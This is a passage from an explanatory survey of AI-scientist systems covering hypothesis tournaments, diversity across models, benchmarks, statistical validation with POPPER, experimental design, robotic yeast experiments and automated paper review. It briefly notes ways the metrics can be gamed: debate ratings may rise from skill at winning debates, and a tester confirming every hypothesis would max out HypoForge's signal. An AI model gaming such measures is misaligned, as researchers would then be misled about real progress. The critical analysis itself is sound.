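With a 200-point lead, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 76% of its debates against B. After each debate, A's rating changes by

K(S − E_A)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. If K is 32, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing.

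The rating measures how often a hypothesis beats others in the same pool, according to the model that judges the debates. It is only relative, since adding 200 points to every rating would not change the predictions of which hypothesis would win. The best of a hundred bad hypotheses will therefore still have a high rating.

### Do higher ratings mean better hypotheses?

Gottweis and colleagues found that, across 203 research goals, later hypotheses were rated higher than earlier ones, with no sign of levelling off. They interpret this as improving quality. But the same kind of model writes, reviews and judges the hypotheses, and the system feeds lessons from past debates back into its prompts. Ratings would also rise if the system were only getting better at winning debates, as scores did with Wu and Raghunathan's untrained critic.

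Some evidence links the ratings to correctness. Google's team reported in 2025 that, on a subset of the GPQA science questions, answers with higher ratings were more often right, and the top-rated answers were right 78.4% of the time. However, those questions have settled answers, which a well-read judge may already know. In a test closer to real research, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding, which is impressive but only one case.

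The drug experiments can't show whether the ratings predict laboratory success, because the drugs tested were ranked highly and an expert had approved them. Testing the ratings would require a comparison with low-rated hypotheses.

The evidence on expert opinion is also thin. Experts ranked outputs from Co-Scientist and three other models, from 1 (best) to 4, for 11 research goals they had set. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is only slightly better than the 2.5 each system would average if all four were equally good. Gottweis and colleagues say that expert preferences appeared to agree with the Elo ratings, and that larger studies are needed. Four language models also preferred Co-Scientist's outputs, but two were Gemini models, and language models used as judges tend to favour writing like their own.

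### Twelve models with similar ideas

Choosing hypotheses by tournament only works well if the hypotheses differ. Bisht and colleagues tested whether they do with 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They used 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and inferred the hypothesis being tested. In the other, they read the full paper and proposed a new hypothesis to extend it. Each model did each task ten times per paper, producing 24,480 hypotheses in total.

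The team converted every hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Hypotheses compared | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered, same model | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Recovered, different providers | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| New, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
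| New, different providers | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| New, about different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

New hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar as repeated attempts by one model. Bisht and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of items, the score is

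exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The score for two hypotheses with similarity s is calculated from the eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A similarity of 0.72 gives 1.5 distinct ideas and 0.64 gives 1.6, so using models from different companies adds only 0.1 to the score for a pair. In materials science, ten new hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

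Bisht and colleagues attribute the convergence to preference training, which rewards answers that human raters find familiar. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because they didn't test base models, which have not had this training. The models may also have learned the same scientific consensus from similar pre-training text. A model's average output length explains little of the convergence, since it correlated only weakly with the model's similarity to other models.

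Much of this similarity may come from the paper in the prompt. Anyone who extends the same study will mention the same materials or genes, and without proposals from human scientists for comparison, nobody can say whether 0.64 is unusually high. The embeddings clearly distinguish hypotheses about different papers, but this doesn't show that they can distinguish two ideas about the same paper. *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of reading lists on the same topic that shared only about 3% of their papers, and the lists' average embeddings still had a similarity of 0.87. Averaging over many papers exaggerates the similarity, so embeddings should distinguish single hypotheses better than this.

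### Scoring a hypothesis by what it predicts

Two correct explanations can use quite different words, so comparing a hypothesis with a reference answer is an unreliable way to score it. MechHypoBench, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, instead scores the hypothesis's predictions. The team takes a mechanism from a published paper, writes it as equations and applies them to conditions recorded in an unrelated real dataset. The equations generate the results, so the team knows exactly what produced them. An agent analyses part of this data, with the scientific terms disguised, and writes an explanation in ordinary language.

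A separate model then reads only the explanation and answers questions about hidden data. In the catalyst example, it might have to predict whether changing only the pretreatment would raise, lower or not affect the reaction's output. The score is the share of these predictions that match the equations.

| Explanation | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
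| True mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and scientific skills | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Mismatched explanation | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No explanation | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The best agent scored well below a written statement of the true mechanism, so the scoring method doesn't account for most of the shortfall. AI-Scientist-v2, a system designed for research, did worse than a general coding agent using the same model. On the hard tasks, every agent that used a different model scored below the mismatched explanations. One reason is that the team scored missing outputs as if the agent had offered no explanation. Another may be that the hard tasks are those where simple overall trends usually predict the wrong direction.

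Scientific skills are written instructions for tasks such as data analysis. Giving agents 32 relevant skills made those using two of the models finish in 10% to 18% less time, but didn't consistently improve their explanations. Giving agents a summary of how the results varied with conditions raised scores by 10 points, while telling them to keep structured notes added only about 2. The agents had apparently missed useful patterns in the data, and better notes didn't make up for that.

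People checked the mechanisms against the papers, labelled the variables in each dataset and reviewed the finished tasks, and the team rebuilt 17 mechanisms as a result. The answers come from the equations, so the benchmark has a firm standard for judging whether a system has rediscovered a known mechanism, but not whether it has found a new one.

### When models find their own evidence

Mo and colleagues' AgentIdeaBench evaluates new ideas, so its scoring has to rely on judgement. Models propose a hypothesis in each of 40 research areas under two conditions. In the static condition, they read a prepared list of papers. In the active condition, they get only the name of the area and up to ten calls to a literature search tool.

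Three model critics score each hypothesis from 1 to 10 on originality (O), impact (I), feasibility (F), clarity (C) and specificity (S). They receive related papers from a new search and must justify the originality score against them, so an idea can't pass as new just because a critic doesn't remember the earlier work. After dropping the highest of the three scores on each quality and averaging the other two, the benchmark calculates

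(2O + 1.5I + F + 0.5C + 0.5S) / 5.5

Searching helped strong models and hurt weak ones. GLM-5.1's score rose from 5.13 to 6.33, while the older Gemma-2 27B's fell from 4.02 to 3.20. Across 28 models, searching raised feasibility by 1.21 points and improved clarity and specificity, but originality didn't change significantly. When the team instead gave models the papers they had found as a fixed list, most of the benefit disappeared. The gain seems to come from deciding what to read next while forming an idea, though searching also gave models several turns to work, unlike the fixed list.

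Human judgement helped shape the scoring. An early version of the critic gave famous human ideas an average of 4.78, below the 5.20 it gave the models' ideas, apparently because it marked down ideas it recognised as already known. Mo and colleagues revised the critic over seven rounds, and the final version gave a set of award-winning papers an average of 7.71. That result is partly built in, because they used landmark human work to correct the critic. In a small separate study of computer science ideas, the critic agreed with the majority of human raters on 77% of pairs, and on 96% of the pairs where the scores were far apart. Mo and colleagues say their human checks support the originality score least.

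### From a promising idea to a finished project

Even expert reviewers may misjudge an idea that nobody has tried. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. For each topic, a Claude model wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 5% were distinct, and a model judged the candidates in a tournament to rank them. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas and slightly less feasible. When sorting strong ideas from weak ones, the reviewers agreed with one another only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the best model judge agreed with them 53% of the time.

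The following year, the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas from the two groups. Each expert spent over 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

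Random assignment makes this strong evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas on paper. But the sample is small, and the ideas came from a 2024 model. The result is also relevant to tournaments like Co-Scientist's, which compare hypotheses at the same stage, before they are tested.

### Training a better proposer

If judging hypotheses on paper is unreliable, experimental results can be used instead. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which chemists trained a conventional machine-learning model on unpublished failed reactions. The model was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. This approach favours whatever works in the laboratory, but it requires records of failed experiments, which journals seldom publish.

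In AI research, a program can run the experiments. In 2026, Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model, with the measured performance of its ideas as the reward. The average idea improved but the best ones did not, because the model converged on simple changes that reliably worked. Rewarding average success discourages ambitious ideas that usually fail.

Citations are available for almost every field. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong and colleagues trained a judge on about 700,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which of each pair had more citations. They then used the judge to reward a model that proposes ideas. Citations reflect human opinion on a large scale, but they measure attention, which also depends on how many people work on a topic. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used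 AI received 4.84 times as many citations, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%. A model rewarded for predicted citations could narrow that range further.

Qian, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *HypoForge*, leave the weights alone and improve written skills instead. A model proposes hypotheses about a dataset, such as what makes people click on a headline, and a model judge scores each one:

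s = D₃D₄D₇ × (D₁D₂D₅D₆)^(1/4)

A judge model scores each hypothesis on seven criteria. Three are tests scored 1 or 0, which check whether the hypothesis is falsifiable, consistent with theory and possible to check with data. The other four are support from the data, causal plausibility, clarity and novelty, each scored from 0 to 1. Failing any of the three tests reduces the overall score to zero. A hypothesis that passes them all and gets 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 on the other criteria scores about 0.75. Another model turns the judge's criticisms into general advice for the next round, and the system keeps that advice only if scores improve.

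On tasks not used for learning, the average score rose from 0.724 without a skill to 0.785 with the learned one. This is weak evidence of better hypotheses, because the same judge guided the learning and did the final scoring. The rise in the share of reference hypotheses that the system found, from 41% to 65%, is more convincing, but that share varied a lot between runs. Qian and colleagues describe the method as working without explicit supervision, but the feedback during learning also compared proposals with reference hypotheses, so existing answers helped shape the skill.

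HypoForge also learns skills for designing and running tests. The training signal is the share of hypotheses already known to be true that its experiments confirm with a statistically significant result. This share rose from 56% to 66%, but a tester that found a significant result for every hypothesis, true or false, would score 100%.

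## How can a hypothesis be tested without a human label?

A hypothesis can be tested without a human label if it predicts something an instrument can measure. For example, if the amino acid arginine makes caffeine more toxic to yeast, then yeast given both should grow less than expected from the separate effects of each. Yeast makes its liquid cloudier as it grows, so a sensor can measure the growth and a program can compare it with the prediction, without anyone judging whether the hypothesis sounds right. People still decide how large a difference counts and whether cloudiness is a fair measure of growth.

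Ross King, who led the development of the first robot scientists, points to a further advantage in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026): the physical world isn't trying to deceive anyone, though it may be hard to understand and measurements may be noisy. An AI scientist can still mislead itself by testing the wrong consequence or misreading the result.

### Simulations, data and experiments

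Proof checkers and code tests are quick and exact, but they apply only to mathematics and programs. Other hypotheses need slower or less certain tests.

| Test | Cost and delay | Noise | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Usually cheap, from seconds to days | Little, and easy to average out | Anything the simulator omits or gets wrong |
| Held-out data | Cheap once the data exist | Fixed by the original measurements | Biases that run through the whole dataset, and whether a correlation is causal |
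| A result not yet published | Cheap for the AI scientist, because someone else ran the experiment | The same as in that experiment | Questions that nobody has investigated |
| A new physical experiment | Often expensive, from hours to months | Variation between samples, instruments and batches | Faulty equipment, or a wrong reading of the result |

A simulator may be a trained model. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes training an agent on scores from a biological foundation model, which is a large model trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. The agent also learns the foundation model's errors, as it would from a model judge, even though the scores look like biological results.

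Held-out data can't reveal a bias that it shares with the rest of the dataset. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients on one machine. A hypothesis that links that machine's image quality to illness would predict illness well on the hospital's held-out scans but fail at other hospitals.

Unpublished results can be used to test a model's hypotheses because the model can't have read them. Co-Scientist was tested this way, and its hypothesis matched the microbiologists' unpublished finding. But the people who write the question already know the answer and may unintentionally include hints, and the test is much weaker once the result is published.

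Physical experiments also need interpretation. *Automating the Practice of Science* (2024) describes A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory that proposes and makes inorganic powders. A-Lab reported dozens of compounds, but researchers later disputed what it had made. Ding and colleagues note that scrutiny of how A-Lab had identified the compounds showed how much its success depended on reliable analysis.

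### Why many cheap tests mislead

Suppose an AI scientist writes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Its test detects 80% of real effects (80% power) and has a false-positive rate of 5%. The test will confirm 80 of the true hypotheses and 45 of the 900 false ones, so only 80 of the 125 confirmed hypotheses, or 64%, are true.

The 5% error rate is the share of false hypotheses that pass the test, not the share of positive results that are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, the same test would produce 8 true findings and about 45 to 50 false ones, so roughly one in seven findings would be true. An AI scientist that writes more hypotheses without writing better ones gets more true and false findings in the same proportion.

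Retesting the 125 positives with an independent test of the same quality would leave 64 true findings and about two false ones, so about 97% of the remaining findings would be true. This takes only 125 more tests but loses 16 true findings. As with repeated checks by a model judge, it works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first.

Testing one hypothesis in several ways causes a similar problem. If an agent tries five independent analyses and reports whichever gives a positive result, a 5% false-positive rate per analysis becomes a 23% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵).

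### POPPER: combining several tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that can keep testing without losing control of this error rate. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute hypotheses. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, which holds that there is no effect. For instance, to test whether a gene regulates an immune signal, it looks for evidence against the claim that the gene does not regulate it.

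1. A design agent proposes a measurable implication of the null hypothesis. It sees the names and descriptions of the available datasets but not the data, so it can't pick a test by looking at the result.
2. A second model checks whether the implication really follows from the null hypothesis, and rejects the test if the link is too weak.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the implication is true.
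4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. It stops when the product is large enough or it has used up its allowance of tests.

An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER calculates it as

e = κ · p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

With κ = ½, this is 0.5/√p. Under the null hypothesis, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the average of 0.5/√p is exactly 1. The product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything on each round of a fair game. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Similarly, rejecting the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α keeps the false-positive rate at or below α, regardless of when testing stops.

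If three tests give p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.05, their e-values are 2.5, 5 and 2.24. The product is about 28, which is above the threshold of 20 for a 5% error rate. The freedom to stop at any time requires stronger evidence, so a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20 on its own. Any p-value above 0.25 reduces the product.

In the paper's example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signal. A search for physical interactions between proteins gave a p-value of 1, which halved the total to 0.5. A correlation between gene activity levels gave a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the total to 2.67. The third test produced no p-value, and a test of rare genetic variants then gave 0.00047. The reported total of 30.78 matches the formula if the third test also halved the total.

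### How well POPPER worked

Huang and colleagues set the permitted error rate at 10%, so the threshold was 10. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and allowed three to five tests per hypothesis. The true hypotheses came from published research and from a laboratory screen that disabled genes across the genome. They created false ones by shuffling the columns of the datasets, which destroyed any real relationships. The table gives the false-positive rates.

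| Method | Published findings | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Combining p-values by Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

POPPER confirmed 64%, 58% and 59% of the true hypotheses in the three sets. In a comparison on interleukin-2, it was about as accurate as nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, and 9.7 times as fast. Nine people are too few to establish that the accuracy was equal.

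These error rates apply to each hypothesis separately, so testing many hypotheses can still produce more false findings than true ones. At the rates for published findings, testing 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, would give about 64 true findings and 93 false ones, so only 41% of the findings would be true. Huang and colleagues suggest extending the method to control the share of false findings directly.

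### When the implication is wrong

The guarantee assumes that if the null hypothesis is true, every implication the agent tests is also true. This assumption can easily fail, as in the correlation test for ZAP70. Some tissues contain more immune cells than others, so genes active mainly in immune cells tend to correlate with interleukin-2 genes, even if they don't regulate them. The test could then correctly reject "no correlation" and still lead to a false conclusion about regulation. With enough data, such a test might give a p-value of 0.0001 and an e-value of 50, which exceeds the threshold without evidence from any other test.

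Error rates are much higher without the relevance check, which is itself a model's judgement. The model rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied, compared with 77% for human raters. When the team analysed POPPER's failures, 17% involved a test that didn't follow from the hypothesis, and 36% involved a misinterpreted p-value. Error rates on shuffled data probably understate the danger, because shuffling also removes the misleading correlations in real data.

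The proof also assumes that the agent's training was independent of the test data, which is hard to ensure with language models. A model trained on papers based on a public dataset may be able to predict which tests will succeed, even if it sees only the column names.

### Choosing the most informative experiment

When experiments are expensive, an AI scientist needs to choose the one that will teach it most. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces a standard rule for this to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. The expected information gain of experiment x is

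EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | x, y)]

where θ is the unknown truth, y is the result, and H is entropy, here a measure of uncertainty about θ. The average, E, runs over the results that the experiment might give. The rule is to run the experiment with the largest expected fall in uncertainty.

Suppose four explanations are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty.

| Experiment | Expected gain |
|---|---|
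| All four explanations predict the same result | 0 bits |
| One explanation predicts a different result from the other three | 0.81 bits |
| Two explanations predict one result and two predict another | 1 bit |
| The same two-against-two test, with a 10% chance of a wrong reading | 0.53 bits |

An experiment that is certain to agree with the favourite explanation provides no evidence for it over its rivals if they predict the same result. Cost can also change how experiments rank. If the noisy version of the two-against-two test costs a third as much as the accurate one, it provides more information for the money.

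The calculation relies on the system's own estimates of how likely each explanation is and what each one predicts. If the true explanation isn't on the list, the system may efficiently choose among wrong ones. The calculation can also be hard to do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on telling chemical mechanisms apart, notes that an exact answer has to average over unknown reaction rates and possible future observations. Its reference method simplifies this by fixing the rates.

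Language models seem to do better when a program applies the rule to their beliefs than when they pick experiments directly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested this on biological data, using beliefs stated by a model called Ibis0. The first experiment the rule chose yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model's first choice, but the two approaches were statistically tied on one of the datasets. Information was measured as a fall in uncertainty, which rewards growing confidence whether or not the belief is correct.

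*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that choosing one experiment at a time can be short-sighted. For example, calibrating an instrument gives no immediate evidence about which explanation is right, but it may make every later measurement more informative.

### AutoDiscovery: surprise as a reward

Expected information gain is calculated before an experiment. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a system after each experiment, based on how much the result changed a model's answers about whether a hypothesis was true. The system receives a dataset but no research question. GPT-4o proposes a hypothesis, and the system asks GPT-4o n times whether the hypothesis is true. Agents then write and run a Python analysis, and the system asks n more times with the results in the prompt.

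If the model answers "true" k₀ times before the analysis and k₁ times after it, its estimated beliefs are

before: (1 + k₀) / (2 + n)

after: (1 + k₀ + k₁) / (2 + 2n)

A result counts as surprising if it moves the model's belief across 50%. For example, suppose the model answers "true" eight times out of ten beforehand, a belief of 75%. If it answers "true" once out of ten afterwards, the belief falls to 10/22, or 45%, and the reward is 1. The formula also counts the earlier answers, so if the model answers "true" three times afterwards, the belief is 55% and the reward is 0. Agarwal and colleagues measure the size of the change as the KL divergence between the two belief distributions, but the search uses only the 1 or 0.

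The search builds a tree in which each new hypothesis follows from earlier ones. It chooses where to continue by adding a branch's average reward to a bonus for branches it has rarely visited:

average surprise + C √(2 log N_parent / N)

where N is the number of visits to the branch, N_parent is the number of visits to its parent, and C sets the size of the bonus.

Only the data and the output of the code come from outside the model. The model supplies the hypothesis, its prior belief in that hypothesis, the analysis and the interpretation of the result. A coding mistake that produces a strange result could therefore earn a reward, and so could a well-known fact that the model had wrong.

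Rewarding surprise also favours chance errors. Suppose the model believes 100 hypotheses, of which 90 are true, and tests each with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The tests will miss 18 true hypotheses and correctly find no support for nine or ten false ones. If the model drops every hypothesis that lacks support, about two-thirds of these surprising reversals will be mistakes. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were reversals of this kind, from supported to unsupported.

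Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with postgraduate training in science or engineering agreed that 67% of its surprising results were surprising, compared with 11% when the search rewarded hypotheses that the model described as surprising. On one dataset, reviewers judged about 98% of a sample of experiments valid and correctly coded. None of these tests measured how many of the findings would hold up in new data.

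### From Adam to the Chalmers yeast laboratory

Robots were testing hypotheses long before language models could write them. King's first robot scientist, Adam, studied yeast enzymes whose genes were unknown. It stored competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and updated the probability of each. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, though only in a narrow and highly structured field. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs. According to *Genesis* (2024), by the team behind both robots, Eve's most important finding was that triclosan, an ingredient in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites.

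King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has since combined Eve with language models. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, and the university announced the results in September 2026 in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026).

People chose to study how added nutrients change the effect of chemical stress on baker's yeast. Logic software and a statistical model, rather than the language model, generated 1,933 hypotheses. The software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, and the statistical model linked those patterns to amino acid levels in strains that each lacked one gene. For example, strains with low resistance to lithium tended to contain less arginine, which suggested that adding arginine would protect yeast from lithium.

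The system picked the hypotheses with the strongest statistical support. GPT-4o wrote several plans for each experiment, another agent using the same model chose one, and a third agent converted it into instructions for the machines. A person checked the plan for safety. Robots then mixed the samples, grew the yeast for 20 hours and prepared it for chemical analysis. Staff prepared stock solutions and occasionally moved plates or files between machines.

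Each condition had at least ten replicates, and each experiment included a control nutrient that the statistical model had not linked to the stress. The control helped show whether an effect was specific to the nutrient being tested or would follow from adding almost any amino acid.

| Nutrient and stress | Effect on resistance | Specific to the nutrient? |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine and caffeine | As predicted: lower | Yes |
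| Glutamate and spermine | As predicted: lower | Yes |
| Glutamate and formic acid | Opposite to prediction | No |
| Glutamine and acetic acid | Opposite to prediction | No |
| Lysine and concentrated sucrose | Opposite to prediction: higher | Yes |
| Arginine and lithium | No clear effect | No |
| Proline and lactic acid | No clear effect | No |
| Aminoadipate and formic acid | As predicted: higher | Yes |
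| Proline and formic acid | No clear effect | No |

Three of the nine predictions were right and passed the control. The aminoadipate hypothesis came from the system's own results. After glutamate did not act as predicted against formic acid, a statistical model searched the chemical measurements from that experiment for substances associated with better growth. The system selected aminoadipate, the highest-ranked substance that the laboratory had in stock, and it partly protected the yeast in the new experiment. The proline and formic acid test needed no new experiment, because proline had served as the control in the aminoadipate run.

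The measurements support the effects on growth better than the explanations for them. Aminoadipate was supposed to work by building up inside the cells, but its measured level in them fell. Aminoadipate and formic acid are also each highly toxic to yeast on their own, which makes their combined effect harder to interpret. Some experiments tested a reversed version of the hypothesis. The caffeine pattern linked less arginine to more resistance, but the experiment tested whether adding arginine reduced resistance, which does not strictly follow from the pattern.

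The confirmation came from replicates and controls on the same equipment. If none of the nine effects were real, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would still be 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). The arginine result has a p-value under 0.001, but the aminoadipate result is reported only as below 0.05, so it most needs repeating. King's own review says that other laboratories should also reproduce such results.

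### Learning from slow and ambiguous results

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from millions of scored responses. A laboratory running 20-hour yeast experiments one at a time, without a break, could complete only 438 in a year. Running plates in parallel would increase that number, but each result would still require materials and quality control. About a third of the 976 chemical measurements in the Chalmers study were checks on the measuring process.

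A failed prediction may also say little about the hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and the intervention works in only 70% of experiments. If the hypothesis is true, an effect appears whenever the intervention works; if it is false, no effect ever appears. Seeing no effect lowers the probability that the hypothesis is true to

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%

The probability falls to zero if a separate measurement shows that the intervention worked, and stays at 50% if it shows that the intervention failed. For this reason, the Chalmers team measured nutrient levels inside the cells, and found that added glutamate didn't reliably raise them. King writes that the ability to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment is one of the abilities more autonomous systems will need.

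When a result arrives months after a system chose the hypothesis, the cells and the dose, it is harder to tell which of those choices explains it. Zitnik and colleagues propose that the AI keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, and that scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Such records help only if the system also stores failures, as the Chalmers database does.

A model can get more practice by training on simulated experiments. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* uses a generative model to simulate possible results and rewards a language model for gathering information. The language model also got better at gathering information in areas it hadn't trained on. This avoids waiting for laboratory results, but the reward is only as reliable as the generative model.

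An agent must also use the real results it receives. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) tested this by giving models randomised results, and concluded that neither open nor proprietary instruction-tuned models used the feedback to choose experiments. Newer agents may be better. *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), from the biotechnology company Owkin, reports that agents given real results after each round found 166% to 185% more of the genes behind a biological effect than random selection did. But a model trained on a lot of biology could beat random selection without using any of the results. Comparing those agents with identical ones given shuffled results would show how much they had learned from the experiments.

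## What have AI scientists found, and how much of the work was theirs?

Besides testing hypotheses, a research project requires someone to choose the problem, judge whether the result is worth reporting and check it independently. Three AI scientists do machine-learning research entirely on computers: The AI Scientist and The Agentic Scientist, both from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, and ScientistTwo, from Google. Robin, from the research laboratory FutureHouse, looks for drugs, and Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, analyses datasets, many of them biological. People and software divide the work differently in each system.

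| System | Who chose the problem? | Who ran the test? | Who judged the result? | Who else checked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | The system, within a theme that people set | The system | Models, then people who picked three papers | Workshop reviewers, who favoured one of the three |
| ScientistTwo | People, through published papers | The system | Models | Nine human reviewers in the team's own study |
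| The Agentic Scientist (conference paper) | People | The system, with some experiments set up by people | People | Conference reviewers |
| Robin | People, who named the disease | People, in a laboratory | Robin, using prompts tuned by experts | Journal reviewers |
| Kosmos | Scientists, who supplied a goal and a dataset | The system, on existing data | Kosmos | Scientists, who supported 79% of a sample of statements |

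Reviewers for journals and conferences read an account of the work and seldom repeat it, so their approval is weaker evidence than a replication.

### The AI Scientist, from idea to manuscript

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe a system that takes a research theme and produces a complete paper in several hours to over 15 hours:

1. It writes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan, and searches a database of papers so that it can drop ideas too close to earlier work.
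2. It writes code for the experiment and runs many versions, arranged as a tree. It repairs some of the versions that crash and extends the promising ones.
3. The experiments go through four stages: getting a prototype to work, tuning its settings, running the main tests, and removing components to find out which ones matter. A model picks the best version at the end of each stage.
4. It repeats experiments with different random starting points, draws graphs and has a model that reads images criticise them.
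5. It writes the paper, searches for references and passes the manuscript to an automated reviewer.

The team tested the system by submitting its papers to a workshop on the failures of deep learning at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. At each stage, people picked the most promising outputs. They chose three final manuscripts for relevance to the theme, working code that matched the idea, and correct formatting. Nobody edited the text. The workshop's reviewers assessed 43 papers and knew that some came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one of the three scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The team withdrew the successful paper before the final decision, as it had planned.

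The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. It also welcomed negative results, which the accepted paper reported. Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers without it. That is true, but someone still had to find those three among the rest, and the system didn't. The team's own researchers judged one of the three good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

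### How well automated reviewers judge papers

The automated reviewer uses o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to write five reviews and combine them into a decision. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with the conference's actual decisions on 2025 papers, which appeared after the model's training data ended. The figures for human reviewers come from a 2021 experiment at another conference, where two committees independently assessed the same papers.

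| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected ones. The two scores match because people reject many good papers, the model accepts many bad ones, and both errors count equally in the average. The difference matters when most papers are weak. If 10 papers in 100 deserved acceptance, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of them along with 47 others, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would deserve it. At the human error rates, 24% would.

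Developers nevertheless use such reviewers to compare AI scientists. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three language models score 75 papers from five systems on a scale of 1 to 5. The highest-scoring system averaged between 2.14 and 2.47, depending on the reviewer, and the others averaged between 1.00 and 1.87. The highest-scoring system may have had an advantage, because the company behind it had also published the research proposals that all five systems worked from.

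### ScientistTwo against published papers

In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system 107 problems taken from papers accepted at leading conferences. For each problem, ScientistTwo lists the published method's limitations, proposes remedies and tries them on part of the benchmark before running all of it. It then writes a paper and submits it to ScholarPeer, a model-based reviewer. If the rating is below 8 out of 10, the system runs more experiments to address the criticisms and revises the paper. A project takes two to three days and costs about $3,800.

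ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 of the 107 cases. The average gain was 25.2% but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. People had already identified each problem, shown that progress was possible and built the means of measuring it.

The claim that the resulting papers beat human ones rests mostly on ratings from two automated reviewers. ScholarPeer's criticisms had shaped the papers, but the Stanford Agentic Reviewer played no part in writing them. Nam and colleagues measured how both reviewers' ratings changed with revision on 49 of the problems.

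| Rounds of review and revision | ScholarPeer's rating | Stanford reviewer's rating | Papers the Stanford reviewer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 73.5% |
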